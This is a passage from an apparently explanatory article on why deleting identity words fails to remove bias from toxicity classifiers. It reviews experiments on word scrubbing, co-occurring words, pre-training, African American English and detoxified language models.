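The model now flags no harmless comments about the group, and the group gap is zero. But it also misses all 1,000 toxic comments, and its 90% accuracy is no better than that of a program that flags nothing.

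The unfairness is still in the scores. A comment with the unlisted word gets 0.40 and any other comment gets 0.06. If a website lowered its cut-off to 0.30 to catch more abuse, the model would again flag 320 of the 400 harmless comments about the group (80%), compared with 430 of the 8,600 others (5%). A site that sorts its moderation queue by score would delay the same comments even without a cut-off.

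The two versions of the example fall on either side of a score of 0.50, which requires an 82% chance that the comment is about the group, because 0.044 + 0.556 × 0.82 = 0.50. Since only one comment in ten is about the group, the odds start at 1 to 9 and have to reach 82 to 18, which is 41 times higher. A single word can raise the odds that much only if it is at least 41 times as common in comments about the group as in other comments. The word was 80 times as common in the first version and 16 times as common in the second.

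Deletion can also be worthwhile when it removes only part of the gap. Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, trained models on American census data and Swiss employment records, with and without a person's sex, race or citizenship. Leaving the attribute out reduced the difference between groups' rates of favourable predictions by 15% to 80%, and accuracy never fell by as much as 1%.

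They attribute this to cases near the cut-off. Logistic regression, the simpler of their two methods, adds the same fixed amount to the raw score of everyone in a group. An amount that raises a probability from 0.90 to 0.95 changes no decision, but the same amount raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.68. Small group weights can therefore decide many borderline cases. If a toxicity classifier works in a similar way, deleting identity words should help most with comments whose other words don't make clear whether they are toxic.

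In an earlier test, *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020) removed gender from the Adult dataset, another collection of American census records, and both the accuracy and the difference between men and women hardly changed. The likely explanation, according to the survey, is that the algorithms could reconstruct gender from the other variables. This is easy in the Adult data, where one column describes some people as "husband" or "wife". The two results are compatible because the benefit of deletion depends on what remains in the data, and a great deal usually remains in free text.

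### Many weak cues

A "redundant encoding" is information about group membership that remains in other features. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) compares it to redlining, the practice of refusing financial services to whole neighbourhoods because of who lives there. The paper adds that such encodings can have a discriminatory effect even if nobody knows about them. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) says that ignoring a protected attribute is ineffective because of these encodings.

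The example above relied on one very telling word, but many weak cues together can have the same effect. *Classification* gives the example of web browsing, where a visit to pinterest.com was slightly more likely to come from a woman. That one signal is far too weak to classify anyone by, but a full browsing history contains many like it, and together they can identify gender fairly accurately. The chapter argues that if gender is removed from such data, training will produce essentially the same classifier from the remaining features.

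Isley and colleagues measured how much information about gender remains in text after a careful clean-up. They took 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy and tried to predict each applicant's gender from a numerical summary of the documents. Given one man and one woman at random, their model ranked the pair correctly 99.6% of the time. After a language model rewrote the documents without names that reveal gender, pronouns, titles, family terms or jobs such as "waitress", the figure fell to 81.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. A model trained on the neutral versions is certain to pass a test that swaps those same signals of gender, for the same reason that a fully scrubbed toxicity classifier passes the swap test. It can still reproduce a bias against women through the subtler patterns that remain.

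If 40 weak words replace the single telling word in the worked example, their effects can add up to the same kind of unfairness. Each weak word occurs in 20% of comments about the group and 5% of other comments, independently of the rest. No single one would look suspicious, since its presence multiplies the odds that a comment is about the group by only 4, and reaching the cut-off takes a factor of 41. Its absence multiplies the odds by 0.84, so a comment reaches the cut-off once it contains seven of the words. Comments about the group contain eight on average and other comments two, so the model would flag 71% of harmless comments about the group and 0.3% of the rest.

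### Why a longer list helps less and less

An obvious response is to add the co-occurring words to the list. Suppose that the comments contain the group's name, the telling word from the first example and the 40 weak words, and that the model uses whatever remains after each deletion as well as possible.

| Words the developer deletes | Harmless comments about the group flagged |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
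| The group's name | 89% |
| The name and the telling word | 71% |
| Those two and 10 weak words | 57% |
| Those two and 20 weak words | 37% |
| Those two and 30 weak words | 12% |
| Those two and all 40 weak words | 0% |

Deleting the name lowers the figure by 11 points, and deleting the telling word lowers it by another 18. Deleting the next ten words lowers it by 14 points in total, because the model relies more on the remaining words each time one is deleted. The table has only 40 weak words, all equally informative. In real text, if a developer deletes the most telling words first, each further word is less specific to the group and more useful for other purposes.

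Panda and colleagues compiled a list of such words from the Wikipedia comments by looking for words that occur with an identity term more often than chance would predict. For "muslim" they found "islam" and "ummah", which a developer might be willing to lose. But the top words for "african" include "south", "color" and "people", and those for "catholic" include "resignation". The list for "gay" includes "lesbian" and "sexuality", but also "sucks", "die" and several obscenities, and deleting those would remove some of the best evidence of real abuse.

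In the invented example, every word is informative only about the group, so the share of toxic comments about the group that the model catches falls in step with the false alarms, from 100% to zero. *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (Kennedy, Jin and colleagues, 2020) reports a milder trade-off from deleting 25 identity words. Accuracy on harmless news articles rose from 78% to 90%, but the share of hateful posts caught fell from 67% to 60%.

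Panda and colleagues note that a search based on co-occurrence also misses some words that substitute for an identity term, because they rarely appear beside it, and cues that exist only as phrases of several words. Their measure also tends to rank rare coincidences highly; one of the top words for "muslim" is the misspelling "tolerent". The Alan Turing Institute's *Attribute Removal (Fairness Through Unawareness)* advises that finding every stand-in variable is practically impossible when the data has many features.

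### How pre-training can restore the link

So far the developer has removed the identity words from both the training data and the texts that the model later scores. If the developer removes them only from the training data, the model will still encounter them when people use them in posts, and a pre-trained model already has representations of those words.

A model like BERT learns its vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words, by guessing hidden words from the words around them. The word "gay" may be the hidden word or part of the context for guessing another. Panda and colleagues suspect that this training entangles identity terms with the words that accompany them. If people on the web often use "gay" near insults, its vector will end up partly similar to the vectors of those insults.

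A simplified classifier shows what fine-tuning then does. Let the toxicity score of a word with vector *v* be *w* · *v*, where *w* is a vector of weights that fine-tuning adjusts, and "·" stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. When a training comment labelled "toxic" contains an insult, training moves *w* a small step *c* in the direction of the insult's vector. The score of "gay" changes too:

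change in score of "gay" = *c* × (*v*_gay · *v*_insult)

If both vectors have length 1 and their similarity is 0.6, "gay" gains 60% as much as the insult does, even though it never appears in the fine-tuning data. In a model without pre-training, the vectors start random and their similarity is close to zero, so "gay" gains almost nothing.

Deleting identity words from the training data may even make this harder to correct. The Wikipedia data had roughly 270 harmless comments containing the word "gay", and each would have penalised a model for giving the word a high score. Once the developer deletes the word, no remaining example can lower its score.

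Some evidence supports this account but does not settle it. Steed and colleagues found that scrubbing the fine-tuning data reduced bias only in models without pre-training, and that their pre-trained model classified the single word "gay" as toxic. They offer the explanation as speculation. Panda and colleagues used test sentences built from templates that differ only in the identity term, so the surrounding words cannot explain why "gay" does worse than other terms. The difference must come from how the model represents the term itself.

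Another result from Steed and colleagues seems to conflict with this. Adding random noise to the word vectors before fine-tuning did not shrink the largest biases, such as the one against "gay". But the fine-tuning data in that experiment still contained the identity terms, so the model could learn the link from the labelled comments even without pre-training. Pre-training should matter most when scrubbing has removed those terms from the fine-tuning data.

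The two routes need different checks. Scrubbing only the training data reduces the count of listed words to zero, but the swap test remains informative because the model still receives "gay" and "straight" as different vectors. Scrubbing the scored texts as well blocks this second route completely, because the model never receives the words. It also makes the swap test useless and leaves the co-occurring words in place.

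Developers who build a classifier by prompting a general language model have no labelled training data to scrub, so whatever associations the model learned in pre-training remain. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested whether such associations carry over to prompted tasks in Llama, Falcon and Mistral models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They measured how strongly each model linked 40 occupations to men or women, first when it continued a text and then when it was instructed to work out whom a pronoun referred to. The correlation between the two measurements was at least 0.94. In a question-answering task, the correlation was at least 0.69 for religion and at least 0.47 for sexual orientation. These are only correlations, and neither task was toxicity classification. Still, they suggest that Steed and colleagues' finding that changes to the pre-trained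 model make little difference after fine-tuning may not hold for models that aren't fine-tuned for the task. Developers who use such models can remove identity words only from the texts the model classifies, and those texts still contain the words that co-occur with them.

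## What happened when researchers removed identity words from toxicity data?

In 2022, Steed and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Oracle Labs removed identity terms from the Wikipedia comments used to train Jigsaw's early models. They removed the terms only from the training data, so the texts that the finished classifier judged could still contain words like "gay". This was one of several changes they tried in order to find out how much of a classifier's unfairness comes from pre-training and how much from the labelled comments.

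### The same groups stayed at the top

The team fine-tuned RoBERTa on just under 130,000 comments and studied 50 identity terms. For each term, they compared the false positive rate on comments that mention it with the rate on harmless comments in general. A ratio of 2 means that the classifier is twice as likely to flag a harmless comment if it contains the term. (The formula printed in the paper counts toxic comments that the model lets through, which is a different error, but the description, charts and regression tables all concern false positives.)

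The 50 ratios show which groups the classifier treats worst. The team correlated the ratios from before and after each change. A correlation of 1 means the terms kept their relative positions, and 0 means the old ratios don't help predict the new ones.

| Model | Mentions removed from the training data | Correlation with the original pattern | Pairs of terms in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | Toxic mentions | 0.99 | 93% |
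| Pre-trained | All mentions | 0.93 | 89% |
| Not pre-trained | None | 0.64 | 70% |
| Not pre-trained | Toxic mentions | −0.11 | 47% |
| Not pre-trained | All mentions | 0.09 | 55% |

The last column is calculated from Kendall's τ, a correlation that uses only the order of the terms. The share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, so chance would give 50%. The team had assumed roughly normal distributions for the ordinary correlation, but a test suggested that the false positive ratios were not normally distributed, so they added τ. The pre-trained model's figures are high on both measures.

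Either pre-training or the identity words in the labelled comments could produce much of the bias. RoBERTa stayed biased when the labelled comments no longer contained those words, and a version that started from random weights learned much of the bias from the labelled comments alone. The bias disappeared only when the team removed both pre-training and the identity words. Steed and colleagues report that, without pre-training, a few remaining mentions of a word like "gay" were enough to bring it back.

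That version was a poor classifier, however. Even with the full training data, it was right on only 67.4% of comments, compared with 94.3% for RoBERTa and about 90% for a program that flagged nothing. The result shows that scrubbing can erase the pattern, but not that it works in a useful classifier.

The most surprising result came from removing only the toxic mentions. Every remaining "gay" in the training data was then in a harmless comment, so the labels linked the word to harmlessness, but a pre-trained model still ranked the groups almost exactly as before. One possible reason is that the harmless comments were mostly long and full of other words that already lowered the score, so training on them did little to change how the model treated the word itself. Without pre-training, removing the toxic mentions did change the ranking, but the team saw less bias only when they removed all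 mentions.

### Did scrubbing lower the rates?

A correlation doesn't measure the level of false positives, so it would stay at 1 even if scrubbing halved the false positive rate for every group. Steed and colleagues report that in pre-trained models with scrubbed training data, a 10% decrease in mentions of a term was associated with a 7.2% lower false positive rate. At face value, scrubbing changed the level of false positives more than it changed the ranking of the groups.

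That figure matches the regression's coefficient for the share of a term's mentions that are toxic (0.716), so it probably concerns toxic mentions rather than all mentions. The regression also gives each model its own constant, which absorbs any fall shared by all the terms. The estimate therefore comes mostly from differences between terms, and it can't show how far the average rate fell as the team removed more mentions.

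It is also unclear whether the team removed whole comments or only the identity words in them. In their list of interventions, they describe deleting a percentage of the comments that mention each term, but in their results they describe deleting mentions. They more likely deleted only the words, because Panda and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the earlier experiment, later described it as removing identity terms.

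The explanation for the surviving pattern depends on whether the team deleted whole comments or only the identity terms. Deleting whole comments also removes the co-occurring words from the training data, so the pattern must come mainly from pre-training. If the team deleted only the terms, those words stayed in comments labelled "toxic", where the model could still learn from them, so the pattern could come from pre-training, from the co-occurring words or from both.

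Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated the experiment with BERT and 25 identity terms. They too found that removing the terms from the training data reduced bias only when the model was not pre-trained and every mention was removed. Their BERT also classified the single word "gay" as toxic. The agreement is useful because BERT and RoBERTa are different models, but the design closely follows the earlier one and has the same ambiguity about words and comments. The paper's optimistic title is based mostly on a second task with biographies, where they also removed co-occurring words.

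### A less prejudiced starting point made little difference

If pre-training can supply the bias, correcting the pre-trained model before fine-tuning might reduce it. The initial evidence seems promising. The more negatively RoBERTa completed sentences about a group before fine-tuning, the more often it tended to wrongly flag comments about that group afterwards, with a correlation of 0.59 across the identity terms. "Gay" and "homosexual" were high on both measures.

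Steed and colleagues then added random noise to the pre-trained model's word vectors, which made its completions less negative and evened out the differences between groups. With one kind of noise, the correlation between the old and new negativity scores was only 0.36, but for the patterns of false positives it was still 0.78. The typical bias fell slightly.

They explain this with a common cause. The same prejudices exist in the general text used for pre-training and in the Wikipedia comments, so the two measurements rise and fall together across groups, although neither has much effect on the other. This is one of the causal forms of Goodhart's law that Manheim and Garrabrant describe. Negativity before fine-tuning predicts unfairness reasonably well as long as nobody interferes with it, but a developer who lowers it directly improves that measurement without changing the classifier much.

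The noise experiments don't show how much pre-training matters when identity terms are missing, because the labelled comments still contained them. *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (2021) tested pre-training directly by varying how often the model had to guess hidden identity words such as "gay" and "black". The model was more easily misled by spurious associations in later tasks, including hate speech detection, if pre-training never hid these words, and more robust if it always hid them.

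### Masking the co-occurring words too

Panda and colleagues suspected that scrubbing failed because of the words around identity terms. To test this, they masked those words as well. They fine-tuned BERT on about 96,000 of the Wikipedia comments. In the training data only, they replaced each masked word with BERT's standard marker for a hidden word.

They chose the co-occurring words by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

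PMI(*x*, *y*) = log [ *p*(*x*, *y*) / ( *p*(*x*) × *p*(*y*) ) ]

Here *p*(*x*) and *p*(*y*) are the shares of texts that contain each word, and *p*(*x*, *y*) is the share that contains both. The team then divided the result by −log *p*(*x*, *y*), so scores run from −1 for words that never appear together to 1 for words that always do. A score of 0 means the words are unrelated.

Suppose "gay" appears in 500 of 100,000 comments. Another word appears in 200 comments, and 100 of those also contain "gay". We would expect the two words to appear together in one comment by chance, so the ratio of actual to expected comments is 100. The PMI is log 100, or 4.61, and dividing by −log 0.001 gives a score of 0.67. A common word like "people" might appear in 10,000 comments, 150 of them with "gay". That is three times the number expected by chance, but the score is only 0.17.

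The method, D-Bias, scores each word against each of the 50 identity terms. If a word's highest score reaches a threshold, D-Bias masks that word throughout the training data, even in comments that don't mention any group. The team chose the threshold based on the classifier's accuracy on a separate set of comments rather than its false positives, so the improvement is unlikely to come from picking a version that happened to have few false positives.

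The researchers tested each classifier on template sentences, which differ only in the identity term, and on real comments not used in training. The false positive rates below are averages across identity terms and five training runs. The averages for real comments include only terms with at least ten test comments.

| Masked in the training data | False positive rate, templates | Accuracy, templates | False positive rate, real comments | Accuracy, real comments |
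|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.31% | 95.9% | 3.55% | 98.4% |
| Identity words | 7.69% | 95.8% | 3.44% | 98.4% |
| Identity words and co-occurring words | 1.81% | 96.6% | 1.69% | 98.1% |
| 30% of all words, at random | 7.72% | 96.0% | 4.87% | 98.4% |

Masking only the identity words made no detectable difference. The changes of 0.38 and 0.11 percentage points were well within the variation between training runs. When the co-occurring words were also masked, the average rate fell by three quarters on templates and by half on real comments, far more than that variation.

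This experiment is the most direct test of the mechanism because it changed only the treatment of the words that co-occur with identity terms. The model, the comments and the masking of identity words stayed the same. If the co-occurring words had played no part, the second and third rows of the table would have been alike. In the other scrubbing experiments, researchers removed identity terms and had to infer where the remaining unfairness came from. The random masking control shows that a classifier doesn't become fairer just from losing a lot of text.

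The templates don't contain the words that usually accompany an identity term, but masking those words in training still lowered the false positive rate on the templates. This fits the earlier account of fine-tuning, in which "gay" picks up toxicity from insults with similar vectors. In real comments, the accompanying words can also contribute to the score directly.

Much of the average comes from two terms. Without masking, BERT flagged practically every harmless template that contained "gay" or "homosexual". An average of 7.31% across 50 terms is a total of about 365 percentage points, and those two terms account for about 200 of them. After D-Bias, the total was about 90 points. The paper gives conflicting rates for "gay" after the repair, but even if every remaining false positive involved those two terms, their average rate would be about 45%, which is still high but less than half of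 what it was.

The results also depend heavily on the type of test text. For "homosexual", the unrepaired classifier's false positive rate was almost 100% on templates but only 8.2% on real comments, which gave it more words to use. D-Bias reduced the rate on real comments to 3.5%.

### What the repair cost, and what else could explain it

On real comments with identity terms, D-Bias reduced false alarms, but average accuracy still fell from 90.7% to 89.8%, so the classifier must have missed more toxic comments. Across all real comments, the error rate rose from 1.57% to 1.95%, an increase of about a quarter.

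The result could have another explanation. The words that most often accompany "gay" in this data include several obscenities, and a classifier that never trains on obscenities may become more lenient towards everyone. The random masking doesn't rule this out, because it left 70% of the insults in place. A stronger control would have masked equally toxic words that have no connection with any group. Accuracy on the templates rose slightly, which is evidence against a general loss of ability, but the experiment can't fully separate the effects of removing information about groups from those of removing information about abuse.

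The team also tried three other ways of masking co-occurring words, with mixed results. One masked the highest-scoring words only in comments that mentioned the relevant identity term. It reduced the false positive rate on templates to 3.81%, but the rate on real comments was 3.58%, no better than without masking. The other two masked words partly at random and also did little for real comments. The reason may be that a co-occurring word can gain weight from any comment in which it appears, and only D-Bias reliably removed the chosen words everywhere. The strongest evidence on real comments therefore comes from one method, one dataset and one model.

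Scrubbing looked more effective in the experiment by Garg and colleagues, whose networks were not pre-trained the way BERT is. They also masked the listed words in the texts that the model scored, so the words themselves could not bias the scores. The marker that replaced them could still do harm, since it received a toxicity score of 0.54 when entered alone, just above the cut-off. Overall performance did not reveal these effects, because all their methods were almost equally good at ranking toxic comments above harmless ones.

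### Leaving out whole comments

An earlier experiment removed whole comments, not just words. *Debiasing Personal Identities in Toxicity Classification* (Bikkanur and Zorian, 2019) used Civil Comments, a public archive of 1.8 million comments from website comment sections. Volunteers had labelled some of these comments with the groups they mention. The researchers fine-tuned one BERT model on an "identity-free" set of 360,975 comments, which left out those labelled as mentioning a group, and another on a mixed set of the same size.

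The two models were nearly equal overall. The chance of scoring a random toxic comment higher than a random harmless one was 0.973 for the identity-free model and 0.970 for the mixed model. For particular groups, the researchers calculated the same chance using harmless comments about the group and toxic comments about other things, where a low value points to false positives. They then used toxic comments about the group and harmless comments about other things, where a low value points to missed abuse.

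| Comments about | Harmless comments score below other toxic ones: mixed | Identity-free | Toxic comments score above other harmless ones: mixed | Identity-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gay people | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Black people | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Muslims | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Christians | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Women | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The chance that a harmless comment about gay people scored higher than a toxic comment about something else fell from 13% to 6%. The chance that a toxic comment about gay people scored lower than a harmless one about something else rose from about 3% to 7%. The identity-free model gave comments about most of the groups lower scores, whether or not they were abusive. It was also slightly worse at telling toxic comments about gay people from harmless ones (0.82 compared with 0.86).

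Bikkanur and Zorian concluded that a model needs comments about groups in its training data to classify such comments well. They attributed part of the difference to the balance of the data, reporting 13 harmless comments for every toxic one in the identity-free set and 5 in the mixed set. But their own table shows that the 5 to 1 ratio applies only to comments about groups. The ratio for the whole mixed set is about 11.5 to 1, too close to 13 to 1 to explain much. A better explanation is that comments about groups were more than twice as likely to be toxic as the rest (16% compared with 7%), and the mixed model had much more opportunity to learn that link than the identity-free model.

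Removing comments from the training data reduced false positives in a pre-trained model, unlike in the experiments with BERT and RoBERTa on Wikipedia comments. The difference makes sense if the words that appear alongside identity words matter, because leaving out a comment removes all its words. It is also some evidence that Steed and colleagues deleted words rather than whole comments, but the datasets and measures are too different to settle the question.

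The removal did not make the model's results equal across groups. The identity-free model still had a value of 0.91 for harmless comments about Black people and 0.97 for those about Christians. Pre-training or differences in what people write about the two groups could explain this gap. The training set may also have still contained mentions of identity, because volunteers had labelled only some of the comments. The paper does not report how much results varied between training runs, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

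### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated Panda and colleagues' comparison on a language model from 2025 or 2026. Sivakumar and colleagues point out that research on how bias carries over from pre-training had focused on fine-tuned BERT-type models. But newer work is relevant to whether a better swap score still comes with fewer unfair false alarms.

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, measured swap-test changes and gaps in error rates in the same models. One of their repairs kept the identity words and added training comments with one group swapped for another. For BERT on Civil Comments, swapping Black and white identity terms changed the model's score by an average of 3.17 points out of 100 before this repair and 0.50 after it. But the gap in false positive rates between comments about the two groups grew from 0.50 to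 5.88 percentage points, and the gap in false negative rates grew from 10.0 to 18.5.

The same repair also improved the swap score for gender and religion. The false positive gap grew from 0.03 to 2.00 points for gender and hardly changed for religion. These sizes may not hold for other comments, because the team found that gaps on one set predicted gaps on another no better than chance. Still, the false positive gap did not clearly shrink in any of the three cases when the swap score improved.

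The results were different for Qwen3-4B, a small general language model from 2025. The team prompted it to classify comments without fine-tuning it, then added an instruction to be fair. With the instruction, the swap scores and the false positive gaps both improved for race, gender and religion. For religion, the false positive measure, which adds up how far each group's rate lies from the average, fell from 21.1 to 4.7. The two measures may have improved together because an instruction applies to the whole comment and not just to the listed words. However, the model classified only 70% to 80% of comments correctly, so it is not a good stand-in for the best systems of 2026.

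Larger models still perform unevenly across groups. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5-mini on 7,838 machine-written texts that people had already labelled. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hateful texts it caught with the share of its flags that were correct, was 0.96 on texts about Christians but 0.75 on texts about Asian people and 0.76 on texts about Black people. In 748 of its 1,066 disagreements with the human labels, it called a harmless text hateful. The texts about each group were different, so these figures don't show whether identity words, other words or the difficulty of the examples caused the gaps.

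For the four models that Wang and Song tested in September 2026, removing identity words from the texts being scored might do more harm than good. The models wrongly flagged identical harmless sentences at similar rates across groups, so there was little of that bias to remove. But they appear to need identity words to recognise hate. For three of the models, explanations of correctly flagged hateful sentences cited the target's membership of a protected group in 69% to 85% of the cases compared.

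The same sentences about women show that a model can miss hate when it doesn't treat the target as a group. One model missed hateful statements about women in 30 sentence patterns. In 22 of these, it described the statement as personal or denied that it targeted a group, even though it cited group membership when the same words were about someone else. Adding a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic did not close the gap. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but replacing "women" with a neutral marker in "I really can't stand women like you" would leave even less evidence that the sentence attacks a group.

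## Which unfair treatment does a list of identity words never detect?

A swap test covers only comments that contain a listed word. *Hierarchical Adversarial Correction to Mitigate Identity Term Bias in Toxicity Detection* (Schäfer, Heid and Klinger, 2024) reports that only 40% of the harmless comments in Civil Comments mention any of the 24 kinds of identity that annotators looked for. Even a list that covered all 24 would leave the other 60% untested.

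A classifier can penalise a dialect, or misread someone who repeats an insult to object to it, and adding group words to the list would not reveal either problem. If the developer has instead forgotten a word for a group, adding it will reveal the problem.

### Words missing from the list

In *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups* (2022), Yee, Schoenauer Sebag and colleagues at Twitter looked for missing words by examining a classifier's mistakes. They audited the company's model for detecting "marginal abuse", meaning posts that are unpleasant but within the rules. Twitter left posts that scored above the threshold on the site but would not recommend them to people who didn't follow the author, so a false positive reduced the author's audience.

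The team fitted a simple model to posts that human annotators had judged, using each post's words to predict whether the classifier had wrongly flagged it. They then read through the 350 of 6,313 words that most strongly predicted a mistake. These included many identity terms from Jigsaw's evaluation list, such as "gay", "trans" and "deaf". They also included "islam", "woman", "girl", "jew" and "POC" (people of colour), which that list lacked, and the names of countries such as Ethiopia and Palestine.

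Anyone can add missing identity words to the list, but other words among the 350 don't name a group. "Racist" and "privileged" may appear when people object to prejudice, and "ass" often has a grammatical function without insulting anyone.

The method can also miss unfair treatment. It excluded words that appeared in fewer than 0.02% of posts, which could leave out terms for small groups. It also treated the annotators' labels as correct, so it could not find mistakes that the annotators and the classifier shared, which seem to be common for one dialect.

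### African American English

African American English (AAE) is a variety of English spoken by many, but not all, African Americans and by some other people. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) tested Perspective API on pairs of sentences with the same meaning. "I saw him yesterday" got a toxicity score of 6%. The AAE version, "I saw his ass yesterday", got 95%, although AAE speakers understand it as harmless. Neither sentence contains an identity term, so a swap test would skip both and scrubbing would leave both unchanged.

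The association between African American English (AAE) and toxicity was already present in the labels. Sap and colleagues studied two widely used collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets. They estimated each tweet's dialect with a model that had learned which words are typical of tweets from neighbourhoods with different racial make-ups. In the smaller collection, the estimated probability that a tweet was in AAE correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive". In the larger one, the correlation with "abusive" was 0.35.

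Some of this could come from how researchers collected the tweets, since the smaller collection began with a search for terms from a hate speech database. To test the labelling separately, the team asked online workers whether each of 1,351 tweets could be offensive to anyone. Some workers saw only the text, some also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and others were prompted to think about the author's likely race. For the AAE tweets, 42.5% of answers were "yes" with the text alone, 33.1% with the dialect and 30.1% with the race prompt. Some workers may have answered "no" to avoid seeming prejudiced, but the tweets were of the same kind in each condition, so the difference comes from what the workers knew about them.

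This makes AAE a different problem from the word "gay" in the Wikipedia data, where the labels were correct but harmless examples were scarce. Some of the labels on AAE tweets are doubtful. If an annotator labels a harmless AAE tweet offensive and the classifier does too, the test counts the prediction as correct, so a false positive rate calculated from such labels can understate the unfairness.

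Even by those labels, a classifier that the team trained on the smaller collection classified 46.3% of non-offensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English, the paper's name for the varieties more typical of white Americans. For the larger collection and the label "abusive", the rates were 26.0% and 4.5%.

The first classifier was more accurate on AAE tweets (94.3%) than on white-aligned ones (87.5%), even though it misclassified 46.3% of the non-offensive AAE tweets. Both can be true only if few AAE tweets in the data were labeled non-offensive. The classifier was wrong on 5.7% of all AAE tweets, so at most 5.7/46.3 of them, or about one in eight, could have had that label.

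Sap and colleagues also ran the classifiers on tweets by people who had stated their race. Tweets by African American authors were 1.5 times as likely to be labeled offensive, although this comparison assumes that both groups write offensive tweets equally often. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found bias against AAE in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets, so the problem isn't specific to one team's annotators.

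A longer list could catch part of this bias. The dialect estimates are based on individual words, and Yee and colleagues cite evidence from a 2022 study by Harris and colleagues that profanity and word choice contribute more to the bias than AAE grammar does. But a developer who put "ass" on the list would have no suitable word to replace it with, because it doesn't name a group. Deleting it everywhere would also remove it from real insults.

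### Methods aimed at words and at dialect

Perhaps a developer could weaken misleading patterns during training without deleting anything. Zhou, Sap and colleagues compared several ways to do this (*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, 2021). They fine-tuned a large version of RoBERTa on 32,000 toxic and 54,000 harmless tweets from the larger of the two collections, leaving out spam.

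One method trains two models together. A simple model receives only the suspect feature, such as the number of swear words or the estimated dialect. The full model receives the whole tweet, and training encourages it to rely on whatever the simple model can't predict. The developer then discards the simple model. When applied to a list of identity terms, slurs and swear words, this method reduced the false positive rate on tweets with swear words from 65% to 45%. But accuracy fell from 94.2% to 90.4%, and the false positive rate on tweets with ordinary identity terms did not improve.

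The other approach is to filter the training data. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tweets by how easily a model learned their labels, then trained new classifiers on a third of the tweets.

| Training | False positives, tweets with identity terms | False positives, AAE tweets | Flagged, white authors | Flagged, Black authors | Ratio of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.2% | 16.8% | 7.2% | 12.6% | 1.74 |
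| Two models, aimed at dialect | not given | 16.1% | 7.5% | 12.6% | 1.67 |
| Random third | 9.3% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 13.2% | 1.60 |
| Hardest third | 6.3% | 13.7% | 6.4% | 11.7% | 1.84 |
| Easiest third | 5.9% | 19.5% | 8.5% | 16.3% | 1.94 |
| Corrected labels for AAE | not given | 12.7% | 6.9% | 10.6% | 1.53 |

The last three columns come from 12,000 tweets by authors who had stated their race. As in the earlier study, they depend on the assumption that both groups write toxic tweets equally often.

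The classifier trained on the easiest third had the lowest false positive rate for identity terms and the highest for AAE. It also flagged Black authors almost twice as often as white ones. A developer who chose the classifier with the lowest rate for identity terms would have picked the worst one for AAE speakers. But the difference on identity terms between this classifier and the one trained on the hardest third was tiny, and well within the variation between training runs.

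Counting words in the training data would have led to yet another conclusion. Identity terms correlated more strongly with the toxic label in the easiest third of the data than in the full data (0.08 compared with 0.04), but the classifier trained on that third made fewer mistakes on harmless tweets containing those terms.

Of the automatic methods, training on the hardest third of the examples reduced bias against African American English (AAE) the most, but the difference between Black and white authors fell only from 5.4 to 5.3 percentage points. Relabelling 954 AAE tweets as harmless reduced bias more than any of these methods, which fits the evidence that annotators' judgements are part of the cause.

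### Language models trained away from toxic text

Toxicity labels also influence models that write text. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied several methods for making text less toxic to GPT-2, a 2019 language model. All the methods relied on labelled examples from Civil Comments.

The team then used perplexity to measure how well each version predicted harmless tweets. A perplexity of 62 means that predicting the next word is, on average, as hard as guessing among 62 equally likely words, so lower is better. Each AAE tweet had the same meaning as a white-aligned one.

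| Model | White-aligned English | AAE | Tweets with identity terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 62 | 193 | 129 |
| Further training on harmless comments | 156 | 540 | 425 |
| Steering by a toxicity classifier | 133 | 425 | 555 |
| Steering by a second language model | 95 | 328 | 384 |

The original model's perplexity was already three times as high for African American English (AAE) as for white-aligned English. Detoxifying the model multiplied perplexity by 1.5 to 2.5 for white-aligned English, by 1.7 to 2.8 for AAE and by 3.0 to 4.3 for tweets with terms such as "gay" or "Muslim". At these settings, the proportional increase was slightly larger for AAE than for white-aligned English, and much larger for tweets with identity terms.

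When the team strengthened detoxification by turning up the steering from the second language model, perplexity on AAE rose from 3.1 to 384.5 times that on white-aligned English. Human judges also compared continuations from each detoxified model with those from the original. For the steering method, they preferred the detoxified model for staying on topic only half as often when the prompt was in AAE as when it was in white-aligned English.

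Xu and colleagues blame the labels. A model that learns to avoid text annotators labeled toxic will also learn to avoid African American English (AAE) and mentions of minorities. A developer with a list of identity words could have found the avoidance of minority mentions by measuring perplexity on tweets that contain those words, but would have needed a separate test for AAE.

Filtering pre-training text may have a similar effect on newer models. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that developers' filters remove a disproportionate amount of African American language, which makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major datasets. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), all six language models tested were more likely to continue African American English text in standard American English than in the original dialect.

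### The same word with opposite uses

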